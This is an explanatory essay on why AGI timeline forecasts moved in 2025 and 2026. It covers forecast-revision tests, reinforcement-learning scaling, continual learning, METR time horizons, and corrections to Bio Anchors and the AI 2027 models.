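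A steady forecast doesn't prove much either. A rational forecaster might hardly change their estimate for years if the only informative event would be a sudden one that never comes. The test also doesn't detect a bad starting estimate if the forecaster then revises it correctly, so a forecaster can pass it and still be wrong about AGI by decades.

The greatest difficulty in applying the test to AGI is that the published forecasts are mainly medians. Augenblick and Rabin show that no amount of movement in a person's expected value for a quantity is suspicious in itself, unless we also know how uncertain they were. Changes in a probability have a natural scale because it must stay between 0% and 100%, but a date has no such limits. Each new median also gives a probability for a different event. If somebody says "50% by 2028" one year and "50% by 2030" the next, we don't know their new probability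 for 2028. The test would require forecasters to publish their probability for the same date every time they revise.

In records of repeated forecasts, people revise their probabilities too much. Augenblick and Rabin used 593,218 probability estimates that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty. It was excessive for 64% of the forecasters, and those who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second, so this seems to be an individual trait. Careless reporting is unlikely to explain the result, because it would require random errors of about 13 percentage points around a belief of 50%. The volunteers were paid for taking part, not for accuracy, which may have made them less careful. On the betting exchange Betfair, where mistakes cost money, the excess was under 5%.

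The excess movement seems to come mainly from minor news. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) showed 500 people signals of sixteen different strengths, each pointing to one of two equally likely answers. People overreacted to signals that were right less than 60% of the time, treating the very weakest as about twice as strong as they were, and underreacted to signals that were right at least two-thirds of the time. The researchers found a similar pattern in sports betting and in options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much while the outcome was far off and news was weak. As the outcome got closer and news became more informative, the excess disappeared or turned into too little movement.

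From week to week, AGI forecasters react mostly to weak news, such as a benchmark score, a disappointing model or an executive's remark, about an outcome that may be years away. If they behave like the people in these studies, they probably revise too much on such news and would revise too little if something decisive happened. This extrapolates from matches that last a few hours and options that expire within months, but it gives some reason to suspect that both the pessimism of 2025 and the alarm of early 2026 went further than the evidence justified.

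## When AI systems do less, or more, than expected

Forecasters most often explain moving their dates by saying that AI systems did less, or more, than expected. By Bayes' rule, a disappointment is weak evidence if it would probably have happened whether AGI was near or far off.

### Early converts to scepticism

One participant in *Has anyone increased their AGI timelines?* recalled that in 2016 AGI felt so near that they founded a startup to build a safe version before 2030. After a couple of years of study, they decided they had been wrong and closed the company. Progress after 2018 fell short of even their lowered expectations, and AGI came to seem so distant that they could no longer make a sensible forecast. Closing the company suggests that the change of mind was sincere, but the founder named no specific obstacle that later systems could be checked against.

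Another participant had predicted in 2018 that full self-driving would arrive by 2023, and he moved his AGI dates back when that began to look unlikely. AI had meanwhile become much better at handling text and images. He took this to mean that abilities would arrive in a different order, and didn't think it brought AGI any closer. He even expected AI to be able to solve all the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, without being AGI.

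Predicting that AGI will be late because self-driving cars were late assumes that driving is easier than most of what AGI must do. People find driving easier than mathematics, but a car has to handle rare events correctly the first time, because it can't undo a crash. A program that writes software can run its code and try again if it fails. The delays to self-driving were therefore good evidence about work in which mistakes are harmful and irreversible, but much weaker evidence about coding or mathematics. If AGI means only cognitive work, it might not need to drive at all.

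A third sceptic in the discussion favoured systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbolic rules. Nearly all the money was going into scaling up neural networks alone, and this sceptic thought the large laboratories were producing fewer original breakthroughs than around 2018. Only someone who already doubts that scaling will work would take this as a reason to expect AGI later.

### Reasoning models and the cost of thinking

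Late in 2024, OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a problem many times, and the training strengthens whatever it did in the successful attempts. RL is easiest in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer.

According to 80,000 Hours, people in the industry hoped that these skills would carry over to messier work, whose results are hard to check. They had some reason to hope so, because training models to follow instructions had carried over to almost everything users asked for. But during 2025 the reasoning models got much better at mathematics and code and still couldn't book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company said the experience had lengthened his timeline, because it closed off one route to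 very rapid progress.

That inference is valid, but how much it should lower a forecast depends on how many other routes to AGI there are. Suppose a forecaster saw a 10% chance that the skills would generalise and bring AGI by 2030, and a 20% chance that AGI would come by then in some other way. Ruling out the first lowers the forecast from 30% to about 22% (20/90). Treating the failed route as the only one would lower it too far. Developers could also train models directly on the messier tasks. 80,000 Hours thought such training would be the explanation if Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, proved good at working on its own.

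The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave a more quantitative reason for pessimism in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He separated improvements in how well a model reasons in a given amount of writing from increases in how much it writes before answering, or its thinking time. According to 80,000 Hours, more than two-thirds of the improvement came from the extra thinking time. Developers pay for training once, but they pay for thinking time with every question. They could afford to go from no thinking time to a minute, but the world didn't have enough chips to go on to ten or a hundred minutes in ordinary use.

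Training more would avoid that recurring cost, but Ord found it a poor substitute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he used OpenAI's benchmark results to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more thinking typically takes 10,000 times more RL training. If the same relationship holds for smaller steps, ten times as much training gives the same gain as only about three times as much thinking (the square root of ten). RL is inefficient because the model has to generate its own attempts, most of which fail. After hundreds of pages of reasoning, it may learn only whether the final answer was right, not which step went wrong. Ord estimated that models gain perhaps a millionth as much information per unit of computing from RL as from learning to predict the next word of human text.

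Ord (2025) concluded in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that progress from added computing power would be slower than people had thought, lengthening AGI timelines. Reinforcement learning (RL) had produced large gains because it started from almost nothing, and Ord expected further increases on that scale to become impractical soon. In his view, the older method of training ever-larger models on text had also stalled.

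His conclusion depends on costs staying high, but they were falling quickly. According to 80,000 Hours, Epoch replied that he had looked at the cost of running the best models at launch, whereas the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a task that costs $500 today will cost $50 to $100 in a year and $5 to $20 in two. On one reasoning test, ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI's cost for the same performance fell from $4,500 a question to $11 in about a year. Epoch also pointed out that the one-millionth figure was based on limited data from early reasoning models.

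Costs can also rise because the tasks are bigger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes comparing the model's cost with what a human would charge for the same work. If one model costs $10 to do a job for which an engineer would charge $100, and its successor costs $100 to do a job for which an engineer would charge $1,000, the cost has risen tenfold, but AI labour is still a tenth of the price of human labour. The trend would move closer to an economic limit only if that fraction rose.

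Several AI researchers had another objection to calling RL inefficient. They said that older models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person more than about ten minutes, however much thinking time they had, while RL-trained models often complete tasks that take people hours. If so, thinking time and training aren't interchangeable, because extra thinking helps only a model that has learned to use it.

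The broadest weakness in the pessimistic argument is that it covers only known methods. AI companies had scaled up training on text, then training on human feedback, then reasoning, and moved on each time as the returns fell. 80,000 Hours cited this history as its reason for not being confident in its own explanation of why AGI forecasts moved later in 2025. Still, three or four successes don't guarantee another, so Ord's findings justified a somewhat later forecast for anyone who had been counting on RL to keep scaling cheaply.

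### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued for later AGI dates based on his own failures with the models. In an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he described spending more than a hundred hours building small AI tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. These are short, self-contained language tasks, which language models should do well. He rated the results five out of ten, but the larger problem was that the models didn't get better with use. A human editor improves over months by noticing small mistakes and learning what the audience likes, whereas a model can pick up his preferences during a session but loses them when it ends.

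Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next one. No student would learn to play from the instructions, however good the instructions became. People in the field call the missing ability continual learning. Patel thought that without it, AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment, even if companies collected much more training data for each job.

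Patel argued that AGI is probably more than a few years away because it must learn on the job, current models can't, and he saw no obvious way to add the ability. The weakest step is inferring a long wait from the lack of an obvious method, because a method can seem out of reach until someone finds it. Patel allowed for this by giving even odds that AI would learn white-collar jobs as easily as a human by 2032, noting that the first GPT model had come out only seven years before he wrote. He also gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes end to end, including chasing up missing invoices. Researchers at Anthropic expected that by the end of 2026. He doubted it would happen that soon because a model has to work on a computer task for a long time before it gets any feedback, and because there is no collection of recorded computer use comparable to the text on the internet.

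So his scepticism amounted to a delay of several years. Someone, evidently Kokotajlo, replied under the essay that they seriously disagreed only about continual learning, which he thought had a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. He argued that once AI could automate coding, research would speed up so much that an advance that seemed as far off as 2032 would come within the same year.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that the gap was a matter of degree. He argued that people learn at work largely by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning can do the same. Current models were worse than people at judging their own work and needed far more examples, he said, but both weaknesses were shrinking. He expected AI to automate AI research before it matched the best humans at learning from few examples.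 If he and Kokotajlo are right that automated research will come first, a missing ability that AGI needs doesn't have to delay AGI much, because automated AI researchers could develop it.

### Greenblatt's two revisions

Greenblatt then revised his own forecast twice in seven months, using METR's time horizon, a measure introduced in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and ran the models on the same tasks. It then fitted a curve to each model's success rate by task length and found the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026). The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the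 model may finish them much faster than a human would.

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave full automation of AI research and development a 25% chance of arriving by the start of 2029 and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. In August, after OpenAI released GPT-5, he lowered these estimates to about 15% and 45%, as he explained in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

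Progress had sped up that year, with time horizons doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. But Greenblatt had thought a jump to eight hours by the summer was quite plausible, and it hadn't happened. His revision shows that a forecaster can push back a forecast even when progress speeds up, if the earlier forecast depended on a larger speedup.

He thought automation by 2029 would probably require models to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. The length of tasks they could complete would have to double every 96 days, and he gave that about a 25% chance. From there, he thought automated research engineering would probably take more than a year, and full automation of research another three to eighteen months. Most routes to automation before 2028 therefore seemed to need a breakthrough.

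A commenter asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into one release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run and kept its most capable systems for later. The same objection applies to any inference from a disappointing product, because a company's best product is not always its best model. Greenblatt had more than seven months of releases to go on. But he expected future doublings to take around 170 days, and he later estimated that they had taken roughly three and a half months over 2025 as a whole.

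Programmers' mood changed more quickly. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on Patel's podcast that AGI was about a decade away and that AI agents lacked continual learning, among other things. In late December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He later said that agents had written about 20% of his code in November and about 80% in December. Agents still couldn't learn on the job, but they had become useful to him anyway. He didn't give a new date for AGI in either remark, so his reversal is evidence about coding tools and only indirectly about timelines.

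Greenblatt reversed his revision in early 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) raises the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%, and a footnote puts it at perhaps 26%. The end of 2028 is the start of 2029, so he had now given three probabilities for practically the same event (25%, 15% and 26%), which AGI forecasters rarely do.

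He roughly halved his odds during 2025 and roughly doubled them in the following months. He therefore treated each batch of evidence as about twice as likely under one answer as under the other, which is not extreme. By Augenblick and Rabin's measure, his forecast moved by a total of about 0.02, while a rational forecaster starting at 25% should expect 0.19 by the time the question is resolved. There is no sign in these figures that he overreacted, though he called his guesses unstable.

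Two things had changed his mind. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 beat his expectations, and Opus 4.6 beat them again a few months later. He had also watched AI complete enormous software projects when the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. In two of his own trials, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of human work on projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years. He spent an hour or two writing the instructions and gave occasional reminders.

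The models managed this despite poor judgement. An AI can write a set of tests for the software it is building and then keep changing the program until it passes. A bad decision wastes time, but the tests eventually reveal it. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on such work to be about four times longer than on METR's tasks, and now thought they were about twenty times longer. Because such work can be checked, developers can train models on it and the models can correct themselves while doing it.

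Forecasters can infer too much from these successes as easily as from the earlier failures. Most AI research is not easy to check. Experiments can be expensive, and someone has to choose the idea and interpret the result. When Greenblatt set his system to improve something in AI research that people had already optimised well, it made as much progress as an expert would in a few days to a little over a week, and spent most of its effort on small adjustments. He judged that "taste", the ability to make good decisions when the answer isn't obvious, was improving much more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks, so his new forecast still left about a 74% chance that full automation would not come by the end of 2028.

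### What a time horizon leaves out

METR's measure has influenced forecasts on both sides, and some forecasters build it into their models. The main objections to it concern the tasks, the success rate and the people.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges between its tasks and ordinary work. A computer can score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended judgement. The tasks involve no other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalise a single mistake. This last difference is one reason long time horizons in software could coexist with slow progress in driving. Witkin also criticises METR for basing the human times on a very small and unrepresentative sample of people.

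Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low standard and that the measure covers software, not general intelligence. When he wrote this in May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success and about four hours at 80%. An employer who needs reliable work would care more about the shorter figure. But where a failed attempt wastes little and is easy to spot, a model that succeeds half the time can try again.

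The human times may be too long as well. METR's testers are capable programmers who often work in unfamiliar code, and a specialist might finish up to ten times faster, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. A "ten-hour" task could then take only one hour for the employee whom the AI might replace. If the ratio stays constant, this lowers the trend but doesn't change how fast it grows. With a doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold overestimate would mean that AI reaches any given task length about a year later than the trend shows.

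By early 2026, the measure was also running out of hard tasks. In January, METR (2026) released a revised set of tasks, which left the long-run doubling time at 196 days. The same month, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, more than double the previous record. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. But METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because so few of the tasks were long enough to test it.

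METR added harder tasks during the year. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on the new tasks with checkable answers. The results aren't exactly comparable because the tasks changed, but Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours, which she rejected in March, now looks better than her revised one.

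A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) found the same rate early in the year and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL used a sizeable share of computing budgets. Growth had not slowed by November. This counts against the idea that the gains from reasoning models were a single jump, though the predicted slowdown could still come by the end of 2027.

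METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results match Greenblatt's experience in the spring.

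Figures from inside AI companies better reflect performance on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

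Naam uses this kind of data to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated AI. He calculates a time horizon at 80% success of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, whereas extrapolating from METR's measure gives figures 33 and 41 times longer. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's own numbers suggest that both he and the people he criticises are describing something real. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two success rates for each month gives very different growth at the two standards:

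| Approximate horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 50 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These figures are rough, because each curve is based on only two points and the 80% values are well below the task lengths that OpenAI reported in those two groups. They show how the same agents could improve quickly on long tasks and still fail at many short ones. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months and was roughly a twelfth of METR's 27 hours, close to the tenfold gap that unfamiliar code might explain. Forecasters should give more weight to the first row if they think AI research can proceed by trial and error, and to the second if they think it needs dependable workers.

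### Whether the obstacles of 2025 went away

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gave forecasters direct evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz reports elsewhere that Kokotajlo had given the acceleration in benchmark trends and other measures about a 4% chance.

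If the estimate is right, the effect on individual researchers must be much larger than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better models come from more computing power as well as better methods, so for AI's help to double overall progress, researchers might have to find better methods two to three times as fast. Finding them takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess was around ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

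Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative for the estimate, and METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agrees that AI is speeding up research but finds it hard to say by how much. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the faster pace. A forecaster who can't see the redacted material should revise their forecast less than METR's staff would.

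Even with that discount, developers seem to have worked around several obstacles without removing them. Skills learned on checkable problems did not transfer to everything, and models still lag on judgement. Developers made progress by training models directly on agents' work and by letting models test their own results. These methods were enough for models to complete large software projects, but not yet to design a useful evaluation.

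The cost of running AI models limited their use less than pessimists had expected, partly because prices fell and partly because customers were willing to pay. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours thought that some agents already cost hundreds of dollars an hour and that nobody would rationally pay ten times more soon. By October, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using $23,000. An AI company may value such work more than other employers would, and it doesn't pay list prices for its own models. Ord was right that running models would account for more of the cost, but people still use them at a scale that seemed uneconomic a few months earlier.

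Continual learning is the clearest example of an obstacle that remains. In November, Patel (2026) still maintained in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models are less productive because they lack certain learning abilities, and he rejected the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. Yet he now expected superintelligence by 2030, although he had once given even odds that AI would learn on the job as humans do by 2032. His new date relies on AI improving AI, the same mechanism Kokotajlo had cited when arguing against him in 2025. OpenAI says humans remain central to its research, so nobody yet knows whether AI can take over the rest of that work without first learning as people do.

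## Corrections to the forecasting model itself

Forecasters sometimes change their dates without any news about AI, because they find a mistake in their own reasoning. These mistakes are easiest to trace when a forecast comes from an explicit model, since other people can check each input. The best-known early example is Bio Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020.

### Bio Anchors

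Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI and when a developer would be able to afford it. The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, had taken about 10²³ FLOP. Nobody knew the figure for AGI, so Cotra derived several guesses from biology and took a weighted average. Some started from the computing power of a human brain and varied with how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. The largest, about 10⁴⁵ FLOP, was an estimate of all the computation that animal brains had performed over the course of evolution.

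She then projected how fast spending on AI would grow, computing would get cheaper and algorithms would improve. Multiplying the three gives the growth of "effective compute", which treats a more efficient algorithm as if it were extra hardware. Her median date for having enough effective compute was about 2050.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of Cotra's model held up well. She was close on spending and the price of computing, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and Epoch later put the figure at 200%. She also didn't account for developers training their models for longer. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold each year, rather than the 3.6-fold her inputs implied, which shortens the time needed for a trillionfold increase from about 22 years to less than 12.

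The 30% figure came mainly from one paper on image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, researchers had cut the computation needed to reach a fixed score by a factor of 44. This halved the computation about every 16 months, an efficiency improvement of 68% a year. Cotra used a lower rate because researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark but could not yet do so for AGI. Measured in doublings per year, the paper's rate was about half the rate Epoch later found, and her adjustment halved it again. Later research showed that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already found the simple improvements. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

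In 2023, the researcher Tom Davidson added the effect of AI helping with AI research, which moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043. With Epoch's growth figures, Davidson's version gives 2030. Many current forecasts agree with that date, but this can't show that the corrected model is right, because AGI hasn't arrived.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* blames the method rather than a single bad input. Multiplying rough guesses can work surprisingly well. If five factors are each wrong by about a factor of two, in random directions, the product is typically wrong by less than a factor of five. But if one of the factors has nothing to do with the answer, the product is worthless, and averaging it with other guesses only hides the problem. The essay's main example is the evolutionary estimate, over 90% of which was computation by nematode worms. Astral Codex Ten answers that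 the highest and lowest guesses cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. So the evolutionary estimate didn't cause the forecast's error, but readers in 2020 still had good reason to distrust a method that included it.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that the model should have used ranges, not single values, for how fast algorithms and prices would improve. Using ranges would have been a simpler and more effective safeguard. The single values made the forecast overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median.

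In 2022, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to 2040. She attributed the change largely to further thought and conversation, not to events. Her reasons didn't include a simple increase in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, so the revision didn't correct the input that later proved most wrong.

### The AI 2027 timeline models

By 2025, forecasters could extend METR's time-horizon trend instead of comparing AI with brains. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) presented two models, built for AI 2027, that predicted when a superhuman coder would arrive. It defined this as AI that does an AI company's coding 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, with 30 times as many copies running as the company has engineers.

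The "time horizon extension" model started from AI's time horizon at 80% success, which was 15 minutes at the time, and an assumed doubling time of 4.5 months. Its date for a superhuman coder depended on how long the horizon had to be. Lifland's median estimate was ten years of human work, and Jurkovic's was six weeks. The model then adjusted the date for the AI's cost and speed, companies' unreleased systems, and AI's own help with research.

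The "benchmarks and gaps" model started from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering tasks. It then added time for each difficulty the benchmark leaves out, such as very large codebases or vague instructions. Lifland's median was 2027 with the time-horizon model and 2028 with this one, and Jurkovic's was 2027 with both. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch put their own estimates into the benchmarks and gaps model and got 2032, so the early dates came from the inputs as much as from the model's structure.

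The most disputed assumption was that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, even without AI's help with research. The doublings would then take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.6 months and so on. Infinitely many such doublings add up to only 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1), after which the horizon would be infinite. Lifland argued that a worker who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month one, while going from a one-day project to a two-day one may require more.

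*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, argues that a curve whose doublings keep getting shorter reaches infinity on the same date wherever it starts. Extending the horizon from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings, which last 73 months at a constant rate and 37 months if each is 10% shorter than the last. If a superhuman coder needs a horizon a thousand times longer than that, it arrives almost four years later at the constant rate but only five months later at the accelerating one. When a Reddit user changed the published model's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

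The past data couldn't determine the shape of the curve either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's measurements about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from 2026 to never, and someone could defend each of them by explaining away some of the data.

titotal also found that the code ignored the curve that the write-up fitted to RE-Bench scores. The forecasters had typed in their own dates. Lifland said that the fit had informed those dates, but Jurkovic expected AI to master the benchmark earlier than the fit's entire 80% range.

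Another of the physicist's tests nearly uncovered a real bug. The formula for AI's help with research, when run backwards in time, implied that progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic estimated that AI had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. A note added to Lifland and Jurkovic's write-up in December 2025 explained that the code had interpolated the wrong quantity. Suppose AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and will make it 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives. The code was supposed to interpolate only the extra speed above 1, which gives 1.87 at the halfway point, but it interpolated the whole multiplier and got 3.06.

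This bug accounts for at least part of what titotal had noticed. For earlier dates, the intended formula levels off at 1, meaning no help from AI, but the faulty one falls toward zero, which makes past research look far too slow. The bug made the model's median about nine months too early. Lifland had said in the first reply to the critique that the authors hadn't looked deeply into this part and that the speed-ups seemed intuitively reasonable.

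Lifland and Kokotajlo did accept several other criticisms and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had publicised didn't represent the model's typical results, and that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in it. They also stopped arguing that growth was accelerating on the grounds that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. titotal had shown that shorter release delays would make true progress slower than it looked.

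But they kept the accelerating curve and argued that forecasts have to include important factors even when data on them is scarce. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* partly sides with them, arguing that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of the technical criticism, and its author had already set the chance of accelerating growth to about zero when experimenting with the code. Even without accelerating growth, Lifland's revised model gave more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. So the critique showed that the data didn't support the early median, but it didn't rule out an early date.

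Lifland first wrote that the criticisms wouldn't move his overall median significantly, then amended this to say they plausibly would. In July 2025 he moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033. The AI Futures Project attributes the change to corrections to the model and to new evidence of "downlift", meaning METR's finding that AI had slowed some programmers down. Nobody has published how much each contributed.

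### The model of December 2025

The AI Futures Project replaced both models at the end of the year. The new AI Futures Model still used METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need, but it simulated in more detail how a company gets there. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) compares it with the old time-horizon model, using Lifland's median inputs. The date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The post divides those five years as follows:

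| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI in research before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting computing power for experiments, not just labour | 1 year |

With the old model's constant doublings, the starting date would have been September 2028 and the shift would have been about three and a quarter years, so the group described the shift as three to five years. Only about 0.6 years of the shift came from time horizons at 80% success growing more slowly than expected. The group said that changes to the model had moved its views more than new evidence.

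The two-year correction came partly from the old model's higher estimates of how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. The bug caused about half of the difference between the old and new estimates, and the old model's more optimistic method of interpolation caused the rest. The old model also ignored diminishing returns. Researchers make the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work, but the model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 20% more research than the one before. A team that suddenly works twice as fast will finish the next doubling in half the time, but after four doublings each one takes about twice as much work, and the team is back to its original pace.

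In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland illustrates the mistake with an AI that could do research a million times faster than people but arrives when software is almost as efficient as it can ever be. That AI would make little progress, although it would transform research today.

The new model conflicted with Kokotajlo's intuition that the automated coder couldn't be more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and moved his forecast later, mostly following the model.

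### How far faster coding can speed up research

Counting computing power for experiments delays the date because faster coding leaves the rest of research as slow as before. Suppose coding takes up 40% of the work and the other 60% consists of waiting for experiments, interpreting them and deciding what to try next. If AI makes coding *s* times as fast and nothing else changes:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4/*s*)

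If coding takes up 40% of research time, doubling its speed makes research 1.25 times as fast. Making coding ten times as fast raises this to 1.56, and making it instant raises it to about 1.7. The 40% is only an illustration, but any fixed share limits the speedup in the same way. For instant coding to make research 15 times as fast, the rest of the work would have to take up less than 7% of research time to begin with.

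Lifland recalled on the podcast that unlimited coding labour gives a speed-up of roughly that size in the new model. The speed-up can be that large because researchers with almost free coding could choose projects that need more programming and fewer large experiments. The fixed-share formula describes what happens if research keeps its present form, so it is a better guide to the next few months than to a company that has reorganised around AI.

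For progress to keep accelerating, AI must also improve at the rest of research. The AI Futures Project focuses on "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, because a researcher with better taste learns more from the same computing power. Better taste leads to more efficient software, which makes it possible to train AI with even better taste. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency increases the research effort that AI can supply, but the next tenfold gain also requires more research. If the added effort outweighs the added difficulty, each gain comes sooner than the last.

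The AI 2027 model assumed that each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first took six months, all the later ones together would take another 14 months. In the new model, with median inputs and counting only improvements in research taste, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so if the first took six months, the fifth would take just over a year. But the doublings still got shorter in 38% of simulations, and growth in computing power speeds up progress in every case. This uncertainty affects the wait between the automated coder and AGI more than the date the automated coder arrives.

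### Forecasting from coding uplift

The December model still depended on guesses about what a time horizon means. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, replacing the accelerating trend with a plain exponential delayed the predicted arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. In April 2026 he cut his estimate of the 80%-success time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project. Most of the group's other changes that month reflected new measurements, but this one changed how he interpreted time horizons.

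In August 2026 the group added two other ways of estimating the date, based on coding uplift and on revenue. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the group assumes that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 at the time and would be 20 when the automated coder arrives. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, that takes 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. At 3.5 months per doubling, a figure the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it takes 15 months, which gives November 2027.

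The choice of endpoint affects the forecast much less than it does with time horizons. If the automated coder required an uplift of 32, as the full model suggests, the wait would be less than four months longer at the slower rate. The present uplift affects the forecast more than the endpoint does, as the table shows.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed to reach 20x | Wait at 5 months each | Wait at 3.5 months each |
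|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 months | 31 months |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 months | 23 months |
| 2x | 4.2 | 21 months | 15 months |
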